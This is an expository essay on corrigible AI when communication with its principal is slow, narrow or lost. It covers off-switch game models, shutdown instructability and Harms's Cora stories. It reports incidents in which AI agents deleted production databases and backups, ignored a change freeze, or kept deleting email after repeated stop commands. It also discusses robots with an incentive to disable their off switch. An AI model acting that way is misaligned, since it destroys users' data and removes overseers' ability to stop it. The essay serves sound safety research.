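# Whether a corrigible AI can stay useful when its instructions cannot reach it

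## What corrigibility needs from communication

Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to be corrigible. A corrigible AI lets its principal, the person or organisation in charge of it, stop, redirect and change it, and it helps the principal do so. Nearly all of this depends on communication, because the principal has to find out what the AI is doing and get orders back to it. An airgap (the separation of a computer system from all outside networks), a long distance, a broken connection or an absent overseer can slow or stop that communication. It is not obvious what a corrigible AI should do while no correction can reach it, or how much useful work it can do in the meantime.

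### Definitions of corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion in answer to a specific worry. An agent that maximises some goal will usually do better by that goal if it keeps pursuing it, so by default it has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off or give it a different one. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

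1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

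Soares and colleagues then reduced the problem to a single shutdown button so that they could study it mathematically. The programmers have a first, possibly flawed, utility function *U*<sub>N</sub>, and the task is to find a combined utility function *U* with five features. It makes shutting down the best choice once someone presses the button. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press, and no reason to cause it. It rewards building other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent maximises *U*<sub>N</sub>. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that meets all five requirements.

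Their model assumes a working connection. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, the agent makes an observation, and then it acts again. For the utility function they study most closely, they prove that an agent that *observes* the press will shut down, and that an agent that observes no press will carry on exactly as a *U*<sub>N</sub>-maximiser would. The model doesn't include a case in which the programmers press the button but the agent doesn't observe it. In that case, the agent would keep pursuing the goal its programmers were trying to interrupt, even with no defect in its motives.

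Later work keeps the assumption in other forms. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with a more general "shutdown request" and requires an agent to shut down on request in given circumstances. This leaves open what happens when someone sends a request that the agent never receives. Thorstad also sets aside the conditions on repairing safety measures and preserving correctability, the two that bear most directly on maintaining a connection. Part of the proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes "Vigilance", meaning that the human shuts the agent down whenever the expected utility of its task turns negative. The human can do this only if news of the trouble and the shutdown command both arrive in time.

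Potham and Harms (2025) use a broader idea of corrigibility in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*. Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They propose an AI whose one overriding objective is to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it, including its architecture, its goals, its actions and their consequences. Such an AI would accept shutdown and protect no goal of its own. It would volunteer its reasoning, uncertainties and possible flaws, and it would stop and ask ("beeping for advice") before making an irreversible or ambiguous decision. Potham and Harms offer this as a research agenda and have not yet trained such a system.

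Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines corrigibility narrowly. A goal is corrigible if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to that goal. An AI with such a goal could spend a decade in a sealed bunker and meet this definition throughout. The AI that Potham and Harms describe could keep its disposition in the bunker, but it could do little of what the disposition is for, because nobody would read its reports or answer its questions. The harm from losing contact therefore depends partly on which kind of corrigibility the builders wanted.

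### Corrigible and correctable

Harms distinguishes corrigibility from mere correctability. In Harms's account, corrigibility is a property of an agent that has a principal, and it should not vary with circumstances. A meeting booked for 3 a.m. instead of 3 p.m. is a correctable mistake, whether or not anyone involved is corrigible. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was also correctable because its developers could change it as they liked. Harms would not call it corrigible, because it did nothing to help them find its flaws.

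Harms's examples show correctability without corrigibility. An AI can also be corrigible without being correctable, if "correctable" describes the situation the AI is in. Soares and colleagues use the word roughly this way when they call the systems of their day correctable, because people could simply stop a system and modify it when they found a bug. For example, if a probe's radio receiver has failed, an onboard AI that would shut down the instant it received the command is corrigible but not correctable, and no improvement to its values would make it correctable.

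Incidents with deployed AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, give this distinction some support. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported failures by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. It concludes that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. Whoever deploys the system sets that interval, so the same model on the same task can fail differently in two deployments. Other failures lie with the agent rather than the communication channel. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database after receiving an explicit order to freeze changes.

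It can be hard for a principal to tell a communication failure from disobedience. If an agent keeps going after someone sends a stop command, either it never received the command or it did not obey. If the agent's reports have stopped as well, the principal has no way to find out which.

### The parts of the link

The link is the two-way channel between an AI and its principal. The AI uses it to send reports, and the principal uses it to send instructions, stop commands and modifications. Each of these can fail separately, and each failure prevents a different kind of correction.

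If the AI's reports fail, the principal won't know that anything needs correcting, even if the channel for sending instructions works perfectly. A cautious principal could still order a halt on a schedule or on suspicion. This pattern is common in the incident record. Wang and colleagues count 152 cases in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people, and 38 in which users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. In one of these incidents, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it admitted the people it should have blocked and no one else. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw.

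When new instructions cannot reach a corrigible AI, it works from old ones. *Why should corrigible agents favor the present*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes up a question of Harms's about contradictory commands given at different times. It seems clear that the agent should follow the latest command, but it is harder to say exactly why. A broken link adds a practical difficulty, because the principal may have given a newer command that the agent has not received. The agent cannot resolve this by asking for advice, because the reply would have to travel over the same link.

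If stop commands fail, the harm keeps growing after someone has noticed it. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on the OpenClaw software begin mass-deleting her email. Repeated stop commands from her phone did not halt it, and by the time she reached her computer and killed the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Wang and colleagues count 42 incidents of failed stop attempts, but these include commands that reached the agent and changed nothing as well as commands that never reached it, so the total doesn't show how often communication failed. They also found that users who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, police officers who unplugged a speaker. A stop command is therefore safer if it has its own path to the system. A distant spacecraft may have no second path,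 and nobody is there to shut it down by hand.

If modifications fail, the principal can still halt or redirect the AI but cannot fix it, and it will have the same flaw when it restarts. Modifications are also the largest thing the link has to carry, so a principal with a slow link may be able to stop an AI but not, in practice, fix it. A stop command needs only a few bits, but a new set of weights for a large model might run to 500 gigabytes, which would take about 46 days to send at one megabit per second.

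The incidents collected by Wang and colleagues show that each class of failure happens, but the counts are weak evidence of how often. One incident can fall into several classes, and the collection comes only from the press and two public databases.

### Ways of being out of reach

An AI is out of reach when a correction cannot arrive before the action it would have corrected. People use "out of reach" for several different situations.

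| Situation | Reports going up | Instructions and stop commands coming down | Modifications coming down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airgapped, principal inside | Arrive | Arrive | Arrive, if people inside can make them or carry them in |
| Airgapped, developer outside | Reach the operators, not the developer | Arrive from the operators only | Wait until someone carries them in |
| Long delay | Arrive late | Arrive late | Arrive late |
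| Intermittent contact | Arrive in batches | Arrive during contact | Arrive during contact, if it lasts long enough |
| Unexplained silence | The AI cannot tell | None arrive | None arrive |
| Dead or missing principal | Have no rightful reader | Have no rightful sender | Have no rightful sender |

An AI on an airgapped server can still be within its principal's reach. People in the room with the server can read its logs, type instructions, load software from a drive and cut the power. If those people are the principal, the AI is as correctable as one on the open internet, and arguably more so, since it has fewer places to send a copy of itself.

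An AI becomes harder to correct when someone needed for the correction cannot reach it. For example, if a company's model runs on a classified military network, the officers inside can stop and redirect it, but the engineers who would know how to fix a flaw cannot see the logs or send an update. Whether this AI is out of its principal's reach depends on who the principal is. If the officers and the company share that role, they can still stop the AI but cannot repair it.

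An AI can handle delayed or intermittent contact fairly well if the timing is predictable. If it knows its next contact is at six o'clock, it can do reversible work until then and hold the rest. Unexplained silence is worse because the AI cannot tell what caused it, and different causes call for different behaviour. The cable may have failed, or the principal may be in a long meeting. The principal may also have read the last report and seen no need to reply, or sent a stop command that never arrived.

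When the principal is dead or missing, the communication channel may still work, and someone may even be sending messages through it, but nobody has the authority to correct the AI. Harms has written short stories about an agent in this position. This case differs from the others because waiting will not end it unless a successor has been named in advance.

### Delay counted in actions

For a given communication delay, an agent that acts faster does more before a correction can reach it. Suppose an agent takes one action a second and is 20 light-minutes from its principal, which is close to Mars's greatest distance from Earth. If the agent makes an error and reports it immediately, the report takes 20 minutes to arrive. Even if the principal responds instantly with a stop command, the command takes another 20 minutes to reach the agent. By then, the agent has taken 2,400 actions since the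 error.

In general the number of actions is

*N* = *r* × (*d*<sub>up</sub> + *h* + *d*<sub>down</sub>)

where *r* is the agent's rate of action, the two *d*s are the travel times of the report and the command, and *h* is the time a human takes to read, understand and decide. The figure of 2,400 assumes that *h* is zero. Ten minutes of human thought would raise it to 3,000.

If the agent is instead in a data centre down the road, messages take almost no time to travel, and the delay is almost entirely *h*. The agent will again have taken 2,400 actions if the principal reads its report after a 40-minute meeting, and 28,800 if the principal reads it after eight hours' sleep. A fast agent with a slow human reader is therefore out of reach in the same sense as the agent near Mars.

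Wang and colleagues report that a Cursor coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's production database and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds. They count 60 incidents in which the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of those, the agent was working with high autonomy. A slower machine can be stopped from much farther away. If a rover 20 light-minutes away makes one move an hour, a prompt stop command will still arrive before its next move.

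*N* is a crude measure because it treats all actions alike. An agent that writes to a scratch file 2,400 times does its principal very little harm, while a single deletion may be irreversible. Asking permission before every action would reduce *N* to zero, but with a 40-minute round trip the agent near Mars could take only 36 actions a day instead of 86,400.

An AI's usefulness while out of contact here means the work it does that the principal wanted done, minus the harm from errors that nobody could stop. The standard is what the principal wanted, not what the AI thought was worth doing. Errors that the principal saw in time to stop but allowed do not count as harm from the loss of contact. Stopping can also be a harmful error. If the principal wanted a cooling pump to keep running, an AI that halts as soon as it loses contact does harm that nobody can prevent.

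## What formal models say about a slow, narrow or missing link

An AI that has lost contact can do harm by stopping, as with the cooling pump, or by carrying on with a mistake. Formal models of oversight can be used to calculate which choice is better. Most of them assume that the principal's answer arrives, but the simplest is easy to adapt to cases where the answer sometimes doesn't arrive.

### The off-switch game

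Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is. The robot is considering a single action, which has some value *U* to the human. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

1. It can act at once and bypass the human, who then gets *U*.
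2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer, which means telling the human what it proposes and waiting. The human then either allows the action, for *U*, or switches the robot off, for 0.

A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and blocks it when *U* is negative, so deferring keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. On average, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

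Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the better of the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is very confident. If the chance of +10 is 99 percent, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9.

The agent gains from waiting only because the human's decision is related to the value of the action. If the off switch fires at random, for example because of a lightning strike, the expected value of waiting is a weighted average of *U* and 0, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. A timer that shuts an agent down whenever its connection drops is similar, since a dropped connection usually has nothing to do with whether the action was good. The off-switch game therefore gives an agent a reason to keep its principal's switch working, but no reason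 to keep such a timer.

### A link that works some of the time

Now suppose the exchange succeeds only with probability *q*, where success means that the agent's request arrives, the principal decides, and the answer gets back in time. Otherwise the agent hears nothing and takes its default action for that case.

If silence means stop, the agent gets the 6 from perfect deference when the link works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 6*q*. If silence means go, it still gets 6 when the link works but gets the −2 from acting blindly when it doesn't, for an average of 6*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 8*q* − 2. Stopping is better whenever *q* is below 1.

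Going ahead on silence becomes the better default if the action is a little more promising. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, acting blindly is worth +4.

| | +10 with probability 0.6 | +10 with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer over a perfect link | 6 | 8 |
| Defer, silence means stop | 6*q* | 8*q* |
| Defer, silence means go | 8*q* − 2 | 4 + 4*q* |

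The two defaults, going ahead and stopping, differ only when the link fails, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Going ahead therefore beats stopping by (1 − *q*) × E[*U*], where E[*U*] is the agent's own estimate of what the action is worth. Which default is better depends on whether that estimate is positive or negative, which is what the principal's oversight was there to check. The quality of the link affects only how much the choice matters.

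In this example the estimate changes sign when the chance of +10 is two thirds. Suppose the true chance is 0.6 but the agent believes it is 0.8. The mistake has no effect over a perfect link, because the agent defers anyway and the principal blocks the bad cases. If the link works half the time, the agent goes ahead when it hears nothing and averages 2, whereas stopping would average 3. With no link, it averages −2 instead of 0.

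An agent can also be too cautious. If it believes 0.6 when the truth is 0.8, it stops when it hears nothing, and with no link it gets 0 when it could have had 4. With these numbers, excess caution does more damage than overconfidence, but that changes when the bad outcome is rare and severe. An action that usually gains 10 but occasionally loses 1,000 is worth about +5 on average if the probability of the loss is 0.5 percent, and about −40 if it is 5 percent. The agent may not be able to tell from experience which probability is correct, because even at 5 percent it has about a 36 percent chance of taking the action 20 times in a row without a loss.

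One response is to fix the default in advance so that it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. Harms favours a rule of stopping. But in the off-switch game, a fixed default also affects whether the agent asks. If silence always means stop, deferring in the 0.8 case is worth 8*q* and acting is worth 4, so an agent that expects a poor connection, with *q* below one half, would act without asking. An agent that picks its own default has no reason to skip the question, because asking always improves on its best alternative by *q* times the gain from a perfect link. A fixed rule of stopping therefore protects against a bad estimate but needs something besides expected value to keep the agent asking. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers one option, which is to rank deference strictly above the task.

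All of this assumes the link fails just as often for good actions as for bad ones. If it doesn't, silence is evidence about whether the action is good. Suppose the link works 90 percent of the time when the action is good but only 20 percent of the time when it is bad, perhaps because the storm that makes the action dangerous also blocks the radio. In the 0.8 case, silence then lowers the chance that the action is good from 80 percent to one third, and the value of going ahead falls from +4 to −10. But if a principal reliably answers bad requests and tends to ignore acceptable ones, silence is mildly reassuring.

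### Waiting that costs something

The off-switch game assumes that waiting does not reduce utility. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results need this assumption, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). Over a slow link, waiting often reduces utility a lot. If it reduces utility by *c*, deferring is worthwhile only when *q* times the gain from perfect deference exceeds *c*. In the 0.8 case the gain is 4, so with a link that works half the time (*q* = 0.5), the agent should ask only if *c* is less than 2.

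Two newer models count such costs or let the principal decline to check. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. The off-switch game is a special case in which, among other things, a question from the AI always triggers oversight. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a cost of asking, *c*<sub>ask</sub>, and a cost of overseeing, *c*<sub>ov</sub>. In its simplest version, asking about a risky action improves the result only if

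*b* × (*loss averted* − *c*<sub>ov</sub>) > *c*<sub>ask</sub>

where *b* is the probability that the human knows something that calls for a correction. If *b* is 0.2, the loss is 20 and oversight costs 5, asking is worth up to 3. When the human in this model chooses to trust, the AI's original action goes ahead. A designer who treats a missing answer as trust has therefore made "go" the default on silence, perhaps without noticing.

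### A narrow link

A narrow link can deliver every message on time and still make the principal's answers worse, because the principal has to judge from a short summary. The off-switch game has a way to represent this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, and who allows an action of value *U* with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*U*/β</sup>)

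β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows the human's decision becomes closer to random. In the 0.8 case, deferring to a human with β = 10 is worth about 5.4, compared with 4 for acting. With β = 20, deferring is worth about 3.9, so the robot does slightly better by acting without asking. A principal whose reports have shrunk to one line might well become that much more error-prone.

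For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ<sup>2</sup>, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to defer:

Δ = σ<sup>2</sup> × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

The term E[π′] is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. An uncertain robot with a discerning human should defer, and a confident robot with an undiscerning human should not. One example of the second case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to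 arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that passing a decision up to a person does little good if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

The incentive also weakens if the robot can learn what the human wants another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot might disable its switch and gather the information before deciding. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the available sources of information as well as on how well the agent judges its own uncertainty. For an isolated agent, an archive of its principal's old messages is such a source, and consulting it is much faster than waiting for a reply.

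Garber and colleagues drop the earlier models' assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In their model, the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, but they want the same outcome and the human is perfectly rational. Even then, the AI can do better by sometimes not deferring.

Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A human wants an AI to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unrun is worth 0. Running it pays as follows:

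| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits for approval. A human on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and should refuse. A human on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and should approve. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern. The human keeps the same policy, so the pair now collects +3, −1 and +5 and avoids the −5. The average rises to 7/4, which Garber and colleagues show is the best possible. The gain comes from the legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would have blocked in case it was modern. A human who gets a request can also infer that the code is modern.

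If the AI could report the type of code, it could always defer, because the human would know everything and could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. If instead the human could tell the AI the version number, the AI would know everything and never need to defer, and the average would again be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, a side that can communicate everything it has observed can leave the whole decision to the other. Who should decide therefore depends partly on which direction of communication works. But the principal's observations include their own wishes, which are hard to transmit in full.

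More communication never lowers the best achievable payoff. Both sides can ignore extra messages, so any pair of policies available with a small set of messages is still available with a larger one. But Garber and colleagues prove that more communication sometimes makes the AI defer less.

A small invented game shows how this happens. An AI has found one of three faults in a machine, and only its principal knows which of three models the machine is. All nine combinations are equally likely. The AI can repair the machine at once, leave it alone for a payoff of 0, or wait for the principal to approve or refuse. The repair pays:

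| | Fault X | Fault Y | Fault Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| Model 2 | +4 | −3 | +6 |
| Model 3 | +4 | +6 | −3 |

If the AI cannot send a description of the fault, its best policy is to wait every time. The principal then refuses on model 1 and approves on the other two, which gives an average of 14/9, or about 1.6.

Suppose the AI can now send one of two messages with its request. The messages are best used to distinguish Y from Z, so that the principal approves only the good repairs for each. That leaves no message for X. If the AI waits on X, it has to reuse the message for Y or Z, which confuses the principal and gives an average of at most 17/9. If it repairs X without asking, it loses 1 on model 1 but keeps the messages clear, and the average is 19/9, so the AI defers less when the link is better.

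A third message would let the AI name each fault, and always waiting would again be best, with an average payoff of 20/9. The AI therefore always waits with no messages, waits less often with two, and always waits again with three, while the payoff rises each time. Garber and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for any starting number of messages, there is a game in which adding one more takes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

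Giving the principal more information can also lead the AI to wait less often. In a variant of the File Deletion Game with three operating systems, the AI always waits when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When the human knows the full number, the best policy is for the AI to run one of its two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Garber and colleagues argue that less deference can be a problem even when it raises the shared payoff, because the payoff in a model may leave out some of what the human cares about. People want corrigible AI largely because they expect to write down the wrong goal, so they have reason to care about deference separately from the score. These results come from a single round with optimal play on both sides and messages that don't reduce the payoff, and Garber and colleagues say they don't know how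 often real situations look like their examples. Even so, the results mean a designer cannot assume that a somewhat better link will produce a somewhat more deferential agent.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what it takes for a human to stay in control through shutdown requests. In their model the AI makes a first decision, the human either requests shutdown or doesn't, the AI makes a second decision, and then the system either shuts down or keeps running. Shutting down includes any other agents the AI has created. They call the AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

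- It is obedient. If the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- It ensures vigilance. The human always requests shutdown when, on the information the human has, continuing has a lower expected value than shutting down.
- It is cautious. Shutting the system down has an expected value of at least zero, so the AI cannot avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

If an AI is obedient and cautious and the human is vigilant, the AI has a non-negative expected value for the human, which Carey and Everitt call being beneficial. A vigilant human requests shutdown when continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient AI complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which caution ensures has a non-negative expected value.

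Without a link, obedience fails because a shutdown request never reaches the AI. The definition requires probability 1, so a link that works 99 percent of the time doesn't satisfy it either. Carey and Everitt allow for requests that work without the AI's cooperation, such as pulling the plug on a robot, but someone has to be there to do it.

A principal who receives no reports can still be vigilant, but only in a weak sense, because Carey and Everitt define vigilance relative to what the human knows. Such a principal can be vigilant by always requesting shutdown, or by saying nothing if old information suggests that the system does more good than harm. In the 0.8 case from the off-switch game, the action has an expected value of +4, so vigilance doesn't require a principal without reports to object, even though one time in five a report would have led that principal to object.

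Caution doesn't require a link because it concerns the consequences of shutdown, which builders can arrange before they lose contact, for example by giving the cooling pump a mechanical backup. Carey and Everitt point out that a cautious agent that always shuts down is beneficial, so caution is the condition to secure first if the AI is going to shut down whenever it receives no instructions.

The guarantee's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an agent with an unreliable link can still be beneficial, though the proof no longer covers it. In the 0.6 case, if the agent treats silence as permission to act, the expected value is 8*q* − 2, which is zero or higher when the link works at least a quarter of the time.

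Carey and Everitt recognise that constant supervision may be impractical, and they define an alternative, "shutdown alignment". A shutdown-aligned system shuts down whenever a vigilant human would have had to request it, whether or not anyone does. Combined with caution, this also guarantees a non-negative expected value. It appears to be what an isolated system needs, but it has two difficulties.

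Carey and Everitt consider a cautious system that controls its own shutdown, is uncertain about the human's values and doesn't shut down every time. They prove that it can be shutdown aligned only if it lets a vigilant human instruct it and obeys the shutdown requests it receives. An isolated system cannot receive instructions, so it has to either shut down indiscriminately or be sure enough of its principal's values to act without them. A system with a wrong model of those values can still be sure of them.

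The principal may also change their mind. Carey and Everitt call a system non-obstructive if it would do at least as well as shutting down even if the human's values, and the requests that go with them, changed. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, provided the change doesn't make the human less vigilant. Shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee non-obstruction. An isolated agent might keep serving the wishes its principal had when contact ended, even after the principal wants something else.

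### Learning to ask less often

A principal with a poor link would like an agent that asks many questions at first and few later. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when this is possible. In each of *T* rounds, their agent meets a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through all *T* rounds. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds minus its own. The aim is for both the regret and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as *T* grows.

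"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, and assumes that the mentor's guidance carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in another situation at distance δ, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round is at most *L*δ lower than the mentor's, where *L* is a constant. Even so, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

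The proof divides the situations into many small sections, where advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks gets no advice about most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and the risks accumulate. With *L* = 1, ten thousand sections and a million rounds, a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that guesses every time will be wrong in about half the rounds, and its chance of getting through them all is about 4 in a million, while the mentor would be certain to get through.

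The positive result also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed rule from a known class that isn't too complicated. Plaut and colleagues measure the class's complexity with two standard quantities from learning theory, Littlestone dimension and VC dimension. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the result holds for situations arriving in any order, even one an adversary chooses. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also contain some randomness.

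The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and usually follows one that has agreed with the mentor so far. In some rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor for help to keep the weights accurate. It also asks when a situation is unfamiliar. To check this, it compares the situation with earlier ones in which it asked because of unfamiliarity and the mentor chose the action it is now about to take. If the situation is far from all of them, it asks. The random questions limit how often the algorithm errs, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each error can be. When *n* numbers describe a situation, regret over *T* rounds falls roughly in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+1)</sup>, and the number of questions grows roughly as *T*<sup>(4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)</sup>.

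Both quantities behave as hoped in the limit, but they approach it very slowly. In a run of a million rounds, the algorithm asks random questions in 10 percent of rounds if each situation is described by one number, and in 72 percent if it is described by ten. With ten numbers, lowering the rate to 10 percent would take a run of 10<sup>42</sup> rounds. These figures come from one algorithm with a worst-case guarantee, and an agent in easier conditions might need far fewer questions. Still, the theorem gives no reason to expect that a capable agent will stop needing its principal after a short period of learning.

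The model also assumes a mentor who answers every question before the agent acts, and whose rule never changes. It doesn't cover questions that get no reply, or supply a safe "do nothing" action to fall back on. This matters most in unfamiliar situations. The bound on the number of questions grows with the range of situations the agent encounters, and an agent at a remote site or on a closed network is likely to meet new situations when asking is hardest.

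Ordinary learning theory tolerates mistakes as long as the average loss goes to zero, but a single fatal round makes the whole product zero, so Plaut and colleagues require the total risk to vanish. They left open the case in which an action permanently changes the situations that follow, as when an agent uses up its only spare part. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for such environments. Under standard learning assumptions, its regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time. The total loss can still keep rising while the average falls, and the agent still has to be able to ask for help.

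The assumption about similar situations gives some idea of how long an agent could work alone. If the agent takes *N* actions without contact and copies each from the mentor's choice in a situation at most δ away, its total risk exceeds the mentor's by at most *NL*δ. With *L* = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the 2,400 actions that an agent near Mars takes during one exchange with Earth add at most 2.4 percentage points of risk. For a full day at one action per second, the limit is about 86 points, which guarantees very little.

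## A default of finishing the task and then stopping

A designer who wants an AI to stop when it loses contact has to decide how soon. Halting immediately may leave a job dangerously half done, but an AI that works until someone tells it otherwise may never halt. Harms favours something in between. In short stories from 2024, he describes Cora, a purely corrigible AI who works as a household servant for her principal, Prince. In several of them, Cora has to act when she cannot ask Prince anything, and she usually does what he last told her to do, in the ordinary way, and then stops.

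### When Cora cannot ask

Prince tells Cora to do the laundry. She realises she could send it to a laundry service, earn the money for it in the time she saves, and get more laundry done for less. Prince isn't available to discuss this, so she washes the clothes herself and can suggest the service when he comes back. Her plan may well have been better, but it involved outsiders and a new source of income, and Prince could not have objected before it was under way.

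In another story, Prince sends Cora out for bread. At the store she overhears two townspeople saying that he is gluten-intolerant. She can't check whether he wanted gluten-free bread, so she buys the ordinary kind, partly because the store accepts returns. Harms counts this rigidity as a downside of corrigibility. A good human assistant might have bought the gluten-free loaf, but Cora's job is to follow orders in a way that Prince can predict and correct, and he can easily correct this choice. The return policy matters a lot. If Prince had sent her for a drug and she had overheard that he was allergic to it, buying it would be defensible only if she could warn him before he took it.

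On a different trip to buy bread, a journalist corners Cora and asks about Prince and about politics. Her order doesn't cover this, and she has no time to consult Prince. Even walking away or staying silent would leave an impression that might be impossible to undo. She gives vague, polite answers and says she is busy. When the journalist keeps pressing, she agrees to come back the next day if nothing stops her. Then she hurries home to tell Prince, because she thinks his chance to correct her matters more than the bread. He wants her to give the interview, so they work out beforehand what she should do.

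If Prince dies unexpectedly, Cora has no principal. She finishes any order she is carrying out in a straightforward way, writes a note explaining her situation in case she is wrong about his death, and puts herself into a coma. She would do the same if Prince had been missing for a long time without explanation. Prince can change this in advance by naming a successor or an interim principal for Cora to obey, or by telling her to destroy herself when he dies.

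Cora's coma is a form of dormancy, a state in which an AI stops acting but its principal can revive it. If she goes dormant by mistake, Prince loses some of her time, whereas he would lose her altogether if she destroyed herself by mistake. Dormancy requires that someone can wake the AI. In a house, Prince can walk over to Cora and wake her, but a dormant space probe needs a receiver that stays on. If the receiver has failed, the probe's dormancy is in practice permanent.

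Cora doesn't go dormant at every pause. In one story she wants to ask Prince some questions, and he says he is busy for the next half hour. She judges that nothing terrible will happen in that time if she stays mostly inactive, so she waits.

### The rule behind the stories

Harms doesn't present this behaviour as a rule. He thinks Cora's habits all follow from the single idea of keeping her principal able to correct her. Still, she is consistent enough that a designer could write her default down:

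1. Carry out the order without enlarging it, even if a larger plan would give a better result.
2. Where the order leaves a choice, take the familiar course, and preferably one that the principal can undo.
3. Report doubts when contact returns. If something serious happens that the order doesn't cover, try to restore contact before finishing the task.
4. When the order is done and there is no principal to give another, leave a note and go dormant.

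An explicit order overrides the preference for reversible actions. In one of the stories, Prince tells Cora to kill a burglar. She warns him that he could never correct this mistake and suggests disabling the man instead, but Prince insists and she obeys. Harms includes the story as an example of corrigibility's immorality. The default keeps Prince in control of Cora but doesn't protect anyone from him. A cruel order he gave before losing contact would still apply afterwards.

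### Turning down a good bet

Harms uses a numerical example to separate corrigibility from an attempt to satisfy the principal's preferences. Suppose an AI has a chance to do something its principal would value at +100, such as building a superior copy of itself. There is a 40 percent chance of an irreversible mistake, in which case the principal gets −100 instead. The chance won't last, so the AI can't ask first. On average, going ahead is worth

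0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20

and doing nothing is worth 0. An AI that maximises its principal's expected satisfaction would go ahead. Harms argues that a corrigible AI would decline unless the principal had already ordered the action and confirmed that they understood the risk.

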